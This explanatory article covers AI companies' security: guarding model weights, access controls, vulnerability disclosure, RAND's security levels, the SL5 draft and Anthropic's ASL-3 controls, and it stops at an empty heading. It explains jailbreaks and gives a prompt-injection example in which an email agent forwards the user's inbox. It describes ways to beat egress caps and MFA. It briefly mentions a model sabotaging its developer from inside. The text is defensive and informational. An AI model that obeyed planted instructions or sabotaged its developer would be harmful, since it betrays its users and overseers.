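# Security baselines and vulnerability disclosure at AI companies

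## What AI companies protect and how security flaws get reported

Security at an AI company covers the software it runs, the data customers give it and the models it trains, as well as how outsiders can report weaknesses. A security baseline is the minimum set of controls for all of a company's systems of a given kind. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting weaknesses to whoever can fix them and, later, to the public. Most of these practices are older than modern AI. Those in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security, which reflect what its member developers do, come largely from ordinary cybersecurity.

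### What an AI company holds

An AI company's distinctive asset is its model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, defines as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Training the weights is expensive, but they are stored in files that can be copied like any others. A thief with the files and enough hardware can run the model without paying for it, and can retrain it to drop the refusals its developer built in. Rival developers and foreign intelligence services are the obvious potential thieves. The company can't simply lock the files away. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, a model has to be reachable online to be useful, and that leaves it open to attack.

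*Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a chat product or a programming interface (an API), from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it no longer needs to keep those weights secret, but it still has to protect its other assets.

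| What the company holds | What it is | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The programs and recipes that turn data into a model | Rival developers and states that want to skip years of research |
| Unreleased models | Finished or half-finished models, sometimes without their safeguards | Rivals and states, and criminals if the model is good at hacking |
| Customer conversations | Everything people and businesses type or upload | Blackmailers, fraudsters, industrial spies, governments hunting a critic |
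| API keys | Secret strings by which a customer's program identifies itself and gets billed | Thieves who want to run models on someone else's account, or resell the access |
| Internal tools and agents | Staff chat, code stores, dashboards, and AI agents that carry out tasks with staff permissions | Any intruder, as a route to everything else |

### How one engineer gets to one file

Suppose a model gives garbled answers on a new kind of chip, and an engineer who suspects a damaged copy has to read a single weight file. The basic controls are easiest to understand as the obstacles between her and that file.

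Many companies use single sign-on (SSO), one login that opens many services, so that staff look after one strong credential instead of many weak ones. But anyone who steals the login, or the session it opens, can get into all of those services, so a password alone is not enough protection. The Frontier Model Forum recommends also requiring a proof of identity that resists phishing. The usual example is a hardware key that works only with the genuine login page. The Forum also recommends checking the device, because a laptop's presence on the office network is poor evidence that its user is authorized.

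Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. An employee whose work has been reading test results, for example, must request a new role, a named bundle of permissions, to open a file for a different task. OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal service called AccessManager, in which staff search for the resource they need and a language model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests a role that grants access to it. The aim was to steer people towards narrow roles instead of broad, generic ones. A human checks the suggestion because the model may propose the wrong role.

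The company could make her new role permanent. This standing access is convenient, but it accumulates, and after a few years of projects an engineer may hold permissions for systems she has forgotten about. Time-limited access expires automatically. If hers ends at six this evening, someone who hijacks her account next week has to file a new request, which a colleague may notice. AccessManager grants time-limited access, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

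A company may want to protect its model weights with two-party authorization, a rule that a sensitive action needs a second person's approval. The rule guards against both honest mistakes and dishonest employees. Maginative reported that OpenAI applied a rule of this sort to its unreleased weights. The rule mostly adds delay if the second person approves dozens of requests a day without checking them carefully.

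Once the engineer opens the file, two more controls apply. Logging records who opened what, when and from which machine. It doesn't block access, but it can help the security team spot odd patterns if a person or program reads the logs. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to a thief without the key, but it does little against someone with valid access, because their program has to decrypt the weights to read them.

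Egress control, the last obstacle, limits what data may leave a network and how fast. It protects model weights unusually well because the files are so large. If a model takes up one terabyte and the company caps outgoing traffic from the part of its network that holds the weights at one megabyte a second, a thief needs about eleven and a half days to copy out the whole model and has to stay unnoticed throughout. The cap would not stop someone from stealing an API key, which is only one line of text.

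None of these controls is reliable alone, so the Frontier Model Forum puts "defense in depth" first among its principles. This means using several layers of security, so that if one fails, the others still protect the system. A developer needs more or fewer layers depending on who is trying to get in, and RAND, an American research institute, has based a scale of five security levels on that idea.

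### From discovery to publication

A company's own staff won't find every weakness. If an outsider finds one and publishes it at once, attackers learn about it before there is a fix, but staying quiet leaves users exposed without their knowing. The customary solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder first tells the responsible party privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC steps in when a company doesn't answer, when the two sides are in dispute, or when one weakness affects many companies' products.

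The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises letting researchers test widely but limiting them to the least intrusion that confirms a weakness. The advice appears in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and British, Dutch and Japanese partners. Under this approach, a researcher who notices that changing one number in a chatbot's web address brings up a stranger's conversation should stop almost immediately. Downloading a thousand conversations to demonstrate the flaw would break the rules of most programs.

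A researcher who has found a flaw needs an address to report it to, which can be hard to find. *RFC 9116*, a 2022 specification by Foudil and Shafranovich, addresses this with security.txt, a short text file at a fixed location on a website. The file must contain a way to contact the organization and an expiry date, and it may also link to the disclosure policy. The expiry date is required because a contact address that no longer works is worse than none. An attacker who has taken over the website can change the file to redirect reports to himself, so *RFC 9116* recommends signing it digitally.

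The company should acknowledge the report within a few days (CISA suggests two to three business days). CISA also suggests a reporting channel separate from customer support, whose staff may overlook a report or accidentally leak it. The company then triages the report, which means checking it, rating its severity and deciding who must act. Some reports are vague or describe a problem the company already knows about, but CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* advises companies to assume that reporters mean well, because people who take the trouble to write in usually do.

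The developers then prepare a fix, ideally a patch (a corrected piece of software), though a changed setting or a workaround can also do. In the chatbot's case, they would add a check that the person requesting a conversation owns it. A careful team lets the researcher test the fix and searches the rest of the code for the same mistake, since a programmer who forgot the check once may well have forgotten it elsewhere.

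A weakness in a product that other people run normally gets a CVE, a public identifier made up of those letters, a year and a number. The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record per vulnerability, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same problem. CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* explains that large software vendors generally issue identifiers for their own products, while CERT/CC issues them for cases it coordinates. The catalogue is growing fast. O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that the year's total had passed 67,000 by mid-September 2026, and that AI-assisted research was contributing to the rise.

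The researcher and the company finish by publishing an advisory that covers which versions have the flaw, how serious it is and what to do, and credits the researcher if he agrees. Users of downloaded software still have to install the update. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is both vendor and deployer in CERT/CC's terms, so it can fix the flaw for every customer at once.

### The 90-day deadline

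A private report gives the company time to fix the flaw, but some companies would take as long as they were allowed, so the report comes with a deadline. The best-known deadline is the 90 days used by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious weaknesses in widely used software. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details on day 90, even if the vendor patched the weakness earlier or hasn't patched it at all. If attackers are already exploiting the weakness, the period is seven days. The team has granted five exceptions in twelve years.

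That figure will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028, as Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a patch. Both changes are responses to language models, which have made it more likely that an attacker will find the same weakness during the quiet period. They also let attackers work backwards from a patch to the weakness it repairs so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay as roughly zero. On that assumption, secrecy after a patch protects hardly anyone.

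The vendors that Project Zero consulted reasonably worried that abruptly shortening the disclosure deadline would make weaknesses public before anyone had fixed them. It might also push companies to repair whatever had a deadline ahead of something worse, and a company that knew it couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. These worries explain the gradual schedule, but they do little to justify 90 days as a permanent figure, because an attacker who finds the weakness independently isn't bound by any schedule. Still, Project Zero sets rules only for its own reports. CISA leaves the period open and tells companies to state one in their policy, whether fixed or negotiable, and to avoid undue delay.

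### Payment and permission

A vulnerability disclosure program provides a published channel and rules for reporting vulnerabilities, but doesn't pay for reports. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports. Both have a scope, which defines the systems and kinds of flaw they accept, and a report outside it may earn nothing or go to another department. OpenAI, for instance, directs people who find vulnerabilities to its bug bounty and people who want to report a security incident to an encrypted form. CISA regards the disclosure policy as the first step and a bounty as something to consider afterwards. That order seems right, because a bounty mostly creates a backlog if there aren't people to handle the reports.

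Many researchers care more about permission than money. Looking for weaknesses in someone else's system can resemble a crime, and in the United States the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may apply. Safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules or restrict their accounts. In CISA's sample wording, the company agrees to treat good-faith research as authorized and "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". If a third party sues the researcher, the company will make its authorization known, but it can't guarantee that the suit will fail.

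The sample does not cover accounts. This is a gap for researchers who study closed models, because they need an account to access the model and the company can close that account without going to court.

### Why a model is harder to fix than a program

The chatbot with the leaky web address had a conventional bug. Its code lacked a check, a developer added one, and anyone can repeat the researcher's steps to confirm that they no longer work. Much of what an AI company runs is software of this kind, and the procedure above works for it the same way it would at a bank.

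A model's behaviour comes from weights that training produced and no programmer wrote, so there is usually no line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model, put a filter in front of it or take away some of its tools, but each of these may make a bad behaviour rarer without ending it. A repair that blocks one wording of a request may let a paraphrase through. Most chat products also pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. The company may therefore fail to reproduce a true report, and a few clean runs after a repair are only weak evidence that it worked.

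Two common attacks on models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to produce something its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and the victim is usually the user. For example, a user asks an AI agent to summarize the day's email, one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the agent does so using the user's permissions.

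The older vocabulary of software security fits such cases badly, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a paper that introduces a system for sending one report to several developers, set out four terms:

- A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. It is the broadest term. It requires neither malice nor any harm so far.
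- An incident is "a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations".
- A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use this word.
- A vulnerability has the same definition as a hazard, but it is the word security professionals use, for threats to software security.

The definition of a flaw closely follows CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but broadens "security policy" to include safety and other harms. It therefore covers cases that a security team might otherwise reject. For example, a model that gives dangerous medical advice to an ordinary patient has a flaw, even though nobody has broken into anything. The email agent has both a flaw and a vulnerability as soon as it is deployed, and the incident begins when the inbox's contents leak.

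## RAND's five security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the source of the scale that people usually cite when discussing how well a developer guards its weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including security staff at AI companies, national-security officials and insider-threat specialists. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked, and the leak could not be reversed.

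The scale covers only the theft of weights. It leaves out threats such as the poisoning of training data and most prompt injection, so a company could score well on it and still leak its customers' conversations. RAND chose the weights partly because they are easier to guard than a model's design, which is small enough for an engineer to remember.

### The levels and their attackers

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and defined each security level as the protection needed to stop one category. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

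| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack everyone at once | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic incident response |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions, weights kept only on servers, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person, an interface that resists copying, an insider threat program |
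| SL4 | Most standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, staff integrity tests |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware |

A company can meet much of SL1 by using modern devices and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 mostly means applying ordinary security practices everywhere, so that no server is forgotten and no laptop goes unpatched. RAND also expects a bug bounty at SL2, so reports from outsiders count towards protecting the weights. SL2 assumes that staff are honest, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

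From SL3 on, the company has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows the system better than the people who built it. RAND therefore asks for independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises because more capable attackers may have more zero-days, which are weaknesses the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Two layers may stop an attacker with a couple of zero-days, but a state may have fifty.

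At SL4, companies also stop relying on software for security at the critical points. Confidential computing, for instance, keeps data encrypted in a machine's memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. Companies could not yet reach SL5 when RAND wrote its report, because they would first have to develop several of the controls and would probably need help from the national security community.

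The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3, but they disagreed about almost everything in SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined state. The lower levels are therefore much better supported than SL4 and SL5, which are closer to a compromise between experts who never agreed.

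### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND listed 38 attack routes, in nine groups, to decide which controls belong at each level. Four of the groups are ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as querying a model enough times to train a copy on its answers. The rest are supply chain attacks, physical break-ins, unusual ways into data or networks (wiretaps, for example) and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

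The experts then rated how feasible each route was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with SL1 protection. If a category scored above 1 on a route, the defence against that route had to be in place by the corresponding security level. Eight routes were probably infeasible for attackers below the SL4 category, so a company concerned only about criminals can ignore them.

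The scores look more precise than they are. RAND describes them as a rough centre of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Experts differed widely on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from sources such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. The grouping is more useful than any one score because it shows gaps in a company's defences, such as having no protection against bribed employees after spending the whole budget on patching software.

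### What a stolen login gets a thief

SL1 requires multifactor authentication, so an engineer who works with the weights must log in with both her password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone. This stops a thief who bought her username and password from an old data leak, but not one who also tricks her into entering the code on a fake login page. RAND cites a phishing service that gets past multifactor authentication and costs $400 a month. The person who broke into Uber in 2022 also got past an authentication app by deceiving an employee.

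At SL2 the engineer needs a hardware security key, so ordinary phishing fails. The company also keeps the weights off laptops. The thief's best move now is to take over a computer the engineer uses and record what she types. Intruders did this to an employee of the password manager LastPass. They broke into a home computer through a flaw in media software, which the maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

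SL3 is designed on the assumption that some thief will get this far. A colleague must approve access to the weights, and monitoring is used to detect unusual behaviour. More importantly, even though the engineer is entitled to work with the weights, she can't simply copy them, because she reaches them through a software interface designed to make copying hard. If she suspected a file was damaged, she would run a check through that interface instead of opening the file. A thief with her login gets the same restricted view, which should stop most criminals from stealing the weights this way.

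A state's hackers may know of a zero-day in the interface. At SL4, hardware enforces a limit on output, so they can't remove it just by taking control of the software. At SL5, except for copies in production use, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, so a stolen login is of little use to someone who can't enter the room.

Experts told RAND that even well-defended organizations sometimes give a few people, for instance in operations or the legal department, emergency "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys. A thief who gets one of those logins bypasses most of the other defenses. RAND's SL5 controls rule out such access.

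### The draft standard for SL5

RAND meant its lists of controls as advice. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started turning the top level into requirements that a company could build to. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology (SL5 Task Force, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The first draft, version 0.1, appeared in March 2026. The web edition, updated on June 4, has 43 controls in 10 families.

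The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of these controls have blanks for each organization to fill in. An overlay keeps NIST's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. For example, one control requires access control vestibules, which are pairs of interlocking doors, at "organization-defined locations". The draft specifies every entry to and exit from a "Red Zone", the hardened area where staff may handle protected models.

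Version 0.1 covers only what takes years to prepare, because the Task Force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. A company can tighten its login rules quickly, but adding radio shielding to a finished data centre or vetting hundreds of employees takes much longer. Changes to chips take even longer. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect the weights even if the computer around them is compromised, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips some of that protection still depends on the computer's main processor. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, so an AI developer has to request them before the chip's design is final.

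The design has two zones. The wider SL5 network has no outside connection, and researchers can run experiments there fairly freely. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and run only code that staff have tested and digitally signed. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave, and a physical limit on bandwidth should keep the weights inside even if every other defense fails. The design assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

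Several parts of the draft may not work. It's unclear whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. It's also unclear whether long-distance links between sites can be secured against a state. If they can't, companies would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, and might be unable to train one model across several data centres. The draft also treats a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider threat, but leaves the specific defences to a later version.

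The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. Their help is good evidence that the labs' security staff take SL5 seriously, but weaker evidence that the labs will pay for it.

### What the developers promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, uses RAND's levels by name. It recommends a level for each dangerous capability a model might reach:

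- SL2+ for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks, with large-scale manipulation or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development.
- SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost.

Google created SL2+, which adds to SL2 measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include dedicated insider risk teams and background checks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, describes SL2+ as a higher bar for misuse risks than before. RAND defines SL3 by the threat from insiders and well-resourced criminals, so Google has promised to work on that threat but has not promised to meet SL3.

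Google also adopts only the goals of RAND's levels, not the lists of controls. This fits RAND's warning that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but it makes Google's commitment hard to test. Google can also accept weaker security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models to the same degree.

OpenAI describes its security controls without naming a RAND level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public safety document under Californian law and the EU code of practice, lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging for unreleased weights. OpenAI also rate-limits access to the weights and runs models in sandboxes (sealed-off environments) that restrict outgoing data by default. Outside auditors check the security program against ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two general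 standards for information security. Several of these controls resemble RAND's SL3, but the framework doesn't specify how strong they are. Depending on the rate limit, for example, copying a model could take a thief an afternoon or a year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate document, determines when the company must do more. It requires safeguards during development, as well as at release, for a model that reaches "Critical" capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework didn't yet specify those safeguards. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework again in August.

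The Frontier Model Forum recommends more basic practices than either company commits to, and it doesn't make them conditional on a particular attacker or capability. It recommends phishing-resistant logins, which RAND places at SL2. Its first principle is defense in depth, which RAND turns into a number of independent layers from SL3 on. A developer that followed the Forum's advice well would have a good foundation, but it wouldn't know from that which attackers it could withstand.

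Meta and xAI also have safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which the AI evaluation organization METR compares twelve developers' policies. Having a policy is weak evidence that a developer meets a particular security level, as OpenAI's example shows.

### Whether the leading labs are at SL3

The claim that the leading labs stand at about SL3 rests largely on informed guesswork. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most of them were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some labs were far behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and deals with the labs' security staff, so her estimate deserves some weight. But she also said the information was "not publicly stated anywhere", so outsiders cannot check how she reached it.

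Two months later, the paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* stated flatly that no company was meeting SL3. It cites RAND's report for the definition of the levels, but that report doesn't grade individual companies.

Part of the disagreement between the two statements is about whether to count progress toward SL3 or only its completion. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes every control from SL1 and SL2 plus a long list of its own, so a company with most of them can be "getting to SL3" while still failing to meet it. Both statements are also well over a year old, and companies' security may have changed since.

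Outsiders can see whether a company has a bug bounty, and the company can show its ISO certificate. Neither establishes which security level the company meets, because a bug bounty is an SL2 measure and the certificate covers information security in general. To determine the level, an outsider would need information that is mostly secret: how many people can access the weights, whether the interface prevents copying, and how far a skilled team gets when the company hires it to break in.

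The absence of a known theft is also poor evidence. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Years without a publicly known theft could mean that a lab's protection worked, that no serious attacker tried, or that nobody noticed a theft. "Somewhere between SL2 and SL3 in mid-2025" is about as precise as the public evidence allows, and a better estimate would require an independent audit against RAND's list.

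### The cost to research

Many people at AI companies could probably accept SL3, but the higher levels would change how they work. RAND says SL4 demands much bigger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that required the largest sacrifices. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about output limits, which some thought would impose almost no burden and others considered both harmful and useless.

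Thiergart, who wants SL5, concedes much of this. She thinks the strict compartments used in US government programs, where people see only their own part of the work, would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. Security clearances take too long, many technical staff aren't US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

Google recommends only SL2+ for models that help with cyberattacks, citing the "costs to innovation" and arguing that automated defences and social adaptation would soften the effects of a theft. It adds that its recommended levels will only be effective if the whole field applies them. That is right where several companies have equally capable models, because a thief will go to the worst-guarded one. But it's a poor excuse for weaker security at the leading company, since its model can't be stolen from anyone else.

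In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Much of that effort goes into watching what the models do rather than protecting the weights from theft, so these figures don't quite measure the burden of meeting RAND's higher levels. Still, a leading developer accepted a substantial delay for security, so the burden alone doesn't rule those levels out.

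The main reply is that good design avoids much of the burden. RAND observes that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the full weights, so a company can restrict access to the files and let many people use the model through an interface. Thiergart and colleagues similarly keep the strictest rules inside the enclaves. They want companies to prepare the buildings, chips and staff so that they can switch to SL5 within six months if they decide to, but don't ask them to work at SL5 now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's report, similarly proposes a national program to develop the missing technology so that the United States has the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important.

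This reply is convincing for SL3, where a better interface replaces the habit of copying files, but for SL5 it is still only a plan. Preparing early spreads out the cost of construction, but researchers would still have to work under the restrictions after the switch. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company at SL5 could keep running its models for customers at all.

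## Access controls inside Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has described its internal security in more detail than the other leading labs, so its account best shows what a baseline contains. Most of the detail is in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which it released in May with its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. They differ from RAND's SL3, which should also stop disgruntled employees.

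Anthropic had reserved ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that Opus 4 was such a model but couldn't rule it out, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Some of these deal with jailbreaks, and the rest, which make up the ASL-3 Security Standard, with theft of the model's weights.

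Anthropic says its work on the security standard included more than 100 new controls. It describes four at some length: a limit on outgoing data, two-party authorization, control over which programs run on staff devices, and stricter handling of code changes. Only the limit on outgoing data is unusual, and Anthropic calls it experimental. Many of the other controls follow what security-conscious organizations already do.

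### How long it takes to copy a model

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold its model weights. The table shows how much this would slow a thief under four possible caps, assuming a weight file of 1 terabyte (a million megabytes). The figures are illustrative because Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models or the caps it uses.

| Assumed cap | Seconds needed | Time to copy the whole file |
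|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 100,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 1,000,000 | 11.6 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 10,000,000 | 116 days |

At the highest cap, a thief could copy the whole file overnight. At one megabyte a second, if the security team notices the theft after a full day, the thief has about 86 gigabytes, less than 9% of the file and not a working model. The cap only slows the theft, so it does little good if nobody is watching the traffic.

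A thief could try to shorten the 11.6-day transfer by storing each weight less precisely. This might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and cut the transfer to about three days. If the cap applied to each machine separately, the thief could send the full-size file in pieces through ten machines at once and finish in little more than a day.

The company also has to send answers to its customers. If a typical answer is four kilobytes, 250 million answers add up to a terabyte. A popular chatbot may legitimately send that much, so a cap on outbound data low enough to stop a thief could also cut off customers unless the company separates the two kinds of traffic.

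In 2025, Anthropic described its caps on outbound network traffic as preliminary. It expected to lower them until copying the weights unnoticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems. Introducing the caps had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving and why, which made suspicious flows easier to spot. Anthropic may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Network caps do not prevent someone from stealing a disk that holds the weights.

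### Approvals, laptops and code changes

An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. These controls mainly guard against the theft of a single account. A thief who has taken over an engineer's laptop can file a request in her name, but he also needs her key and a colleague's approval of a made-up justification. The controls also make monitoring easier, because there is less access to watch and each request comes with an explanation.

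The controls are weakest after access is approved. A thief who already controls an engineer's laptop can wait until she gets permission for her own work and then use that permission alongside her. Two employees working together could also get past the controls.

The control on staff devices is binary allowlisting, which lets a laptop run only programs that the company has approved. Traditional antivirus software instead looks for programs already known to be harmful. If an engineer opens an infected attachment on a laptop with an allowlist, the malware doesn't start because it isn't on the list. Allowlisting should prevent thefts that begin with an employee's device, one of six routes of attack that Anthropic considered.

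Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with software that watches for suspicious behaviour, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A more skilled attacker may be able to run instructions inside an approved program such as a web browser. Allowlisting also protects only the company's own devices. The LastPass intruders used an employee's home computer, so a company that relies on allowlisting also has to refuse connections from machines it doesn't manage. Anthropic lists device authorization among its other controls.

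Change management protects the company's own code, since an attacker could steal model weights by adding a few lines to a program that handles them. For the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and makes a particular team responsible for each critical part. Developers must sign their changes cryptographically, so an intruder can't pass off code as a developer's without that developer's signing key. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the extra checks don't slow everyone down. This is reasonable as long as the company correctly judges which files are less sensitive.

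The rest of the baseline is mostly standard. It includes encryption, segmented networks, central logs and honeypots, which are decoys that an honest employee has no reason to touch. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included fake model weights among the decoys. When the standard took effect, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, close to the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had expected to need. Its list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some people or systems could evidently still get around them.

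### Which attackers the standard leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard should protect model weights against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover state-sponsored hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or roughly ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days.

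The ASL-3 standard covers basic insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people with no access to systems that process model weights. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request it for a limited time, regardless of their skill. The engineer who wanted to read one damaged weight file would be a sophisticated insider because she can request access.

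Anthropic introduced this exclusion on May 14, 2025, about a week before it announced the ASL-3 protections. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change looks bigger than the minor revision Anthropic called it. Outsiders don't know how many people can request access, but at a company that trains models it could be a large share of the technical staff. The standard does cover criminal hackers, who often get in by taking over an employee's account. A company that doesn't plan for dishonest engineers may be less prepared for a hacker using an engineer's login, although two-party authorization helps against both.

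The timing also raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the older wording when it launched Opus 4, but no public evidence shows whether it could.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The weapons scenarios it worries about involve many people using a model without safeguards. It thinks a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, is more likely to lead to this than theft is. It adds that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they don't change the risk much.

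But a single employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. In its ASL-3 report from the same month, Anthropic justified protecting the weights by citing the "persistent and unfettered access" that a thief would gain.

Anthropic also considers models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. It worries mainly that such a model could sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it. But theft is a danger too, because a rival could use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

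### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic hosts its weights with large cloud companies, whose staff are also a security risk. Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weights are at most as secure as the company hosting them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. Habryka thought it probably couldn't withstand one from Amazon, Google or Microsoft if executives there approved the theft, because the team would have physical access to the machines. He put the chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6%, but objected that Anthropic's promise made no exception for them.

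Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and hasn't made exceptions. He wouldn't discuss specific partners, but the ASL-3 report requires partners to have equivalent controls, such as protection against insiders and code review by more than one person.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, instead said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy, because "insider" naturally includes people at a partner company who have authorized access. Habryka estimated that this definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access, and thought insiders at Anthropic outnumbered those elsewhere.

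Anthropic's definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky had taken it to mean authorized access to the weights themselves and, even after asking around, wasn't sure why the wording was different. A data centre technician may be able to log in to a machine without having permission to open the weights on it, so the two readings could give very different counts of people with access.

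Habryka has the better case on the wording, but that doesn't show that Anthropic broke its commitment. Whether it did depends on whether a cloud company's staff could copy the weights, and Clinton wouldn't describe the controls that would stop them. Karnofsky's point about priorities is also reasonable. At the capability level in question, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups, and a scheming cloud executive adds little to that risk.

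### The policy now in force

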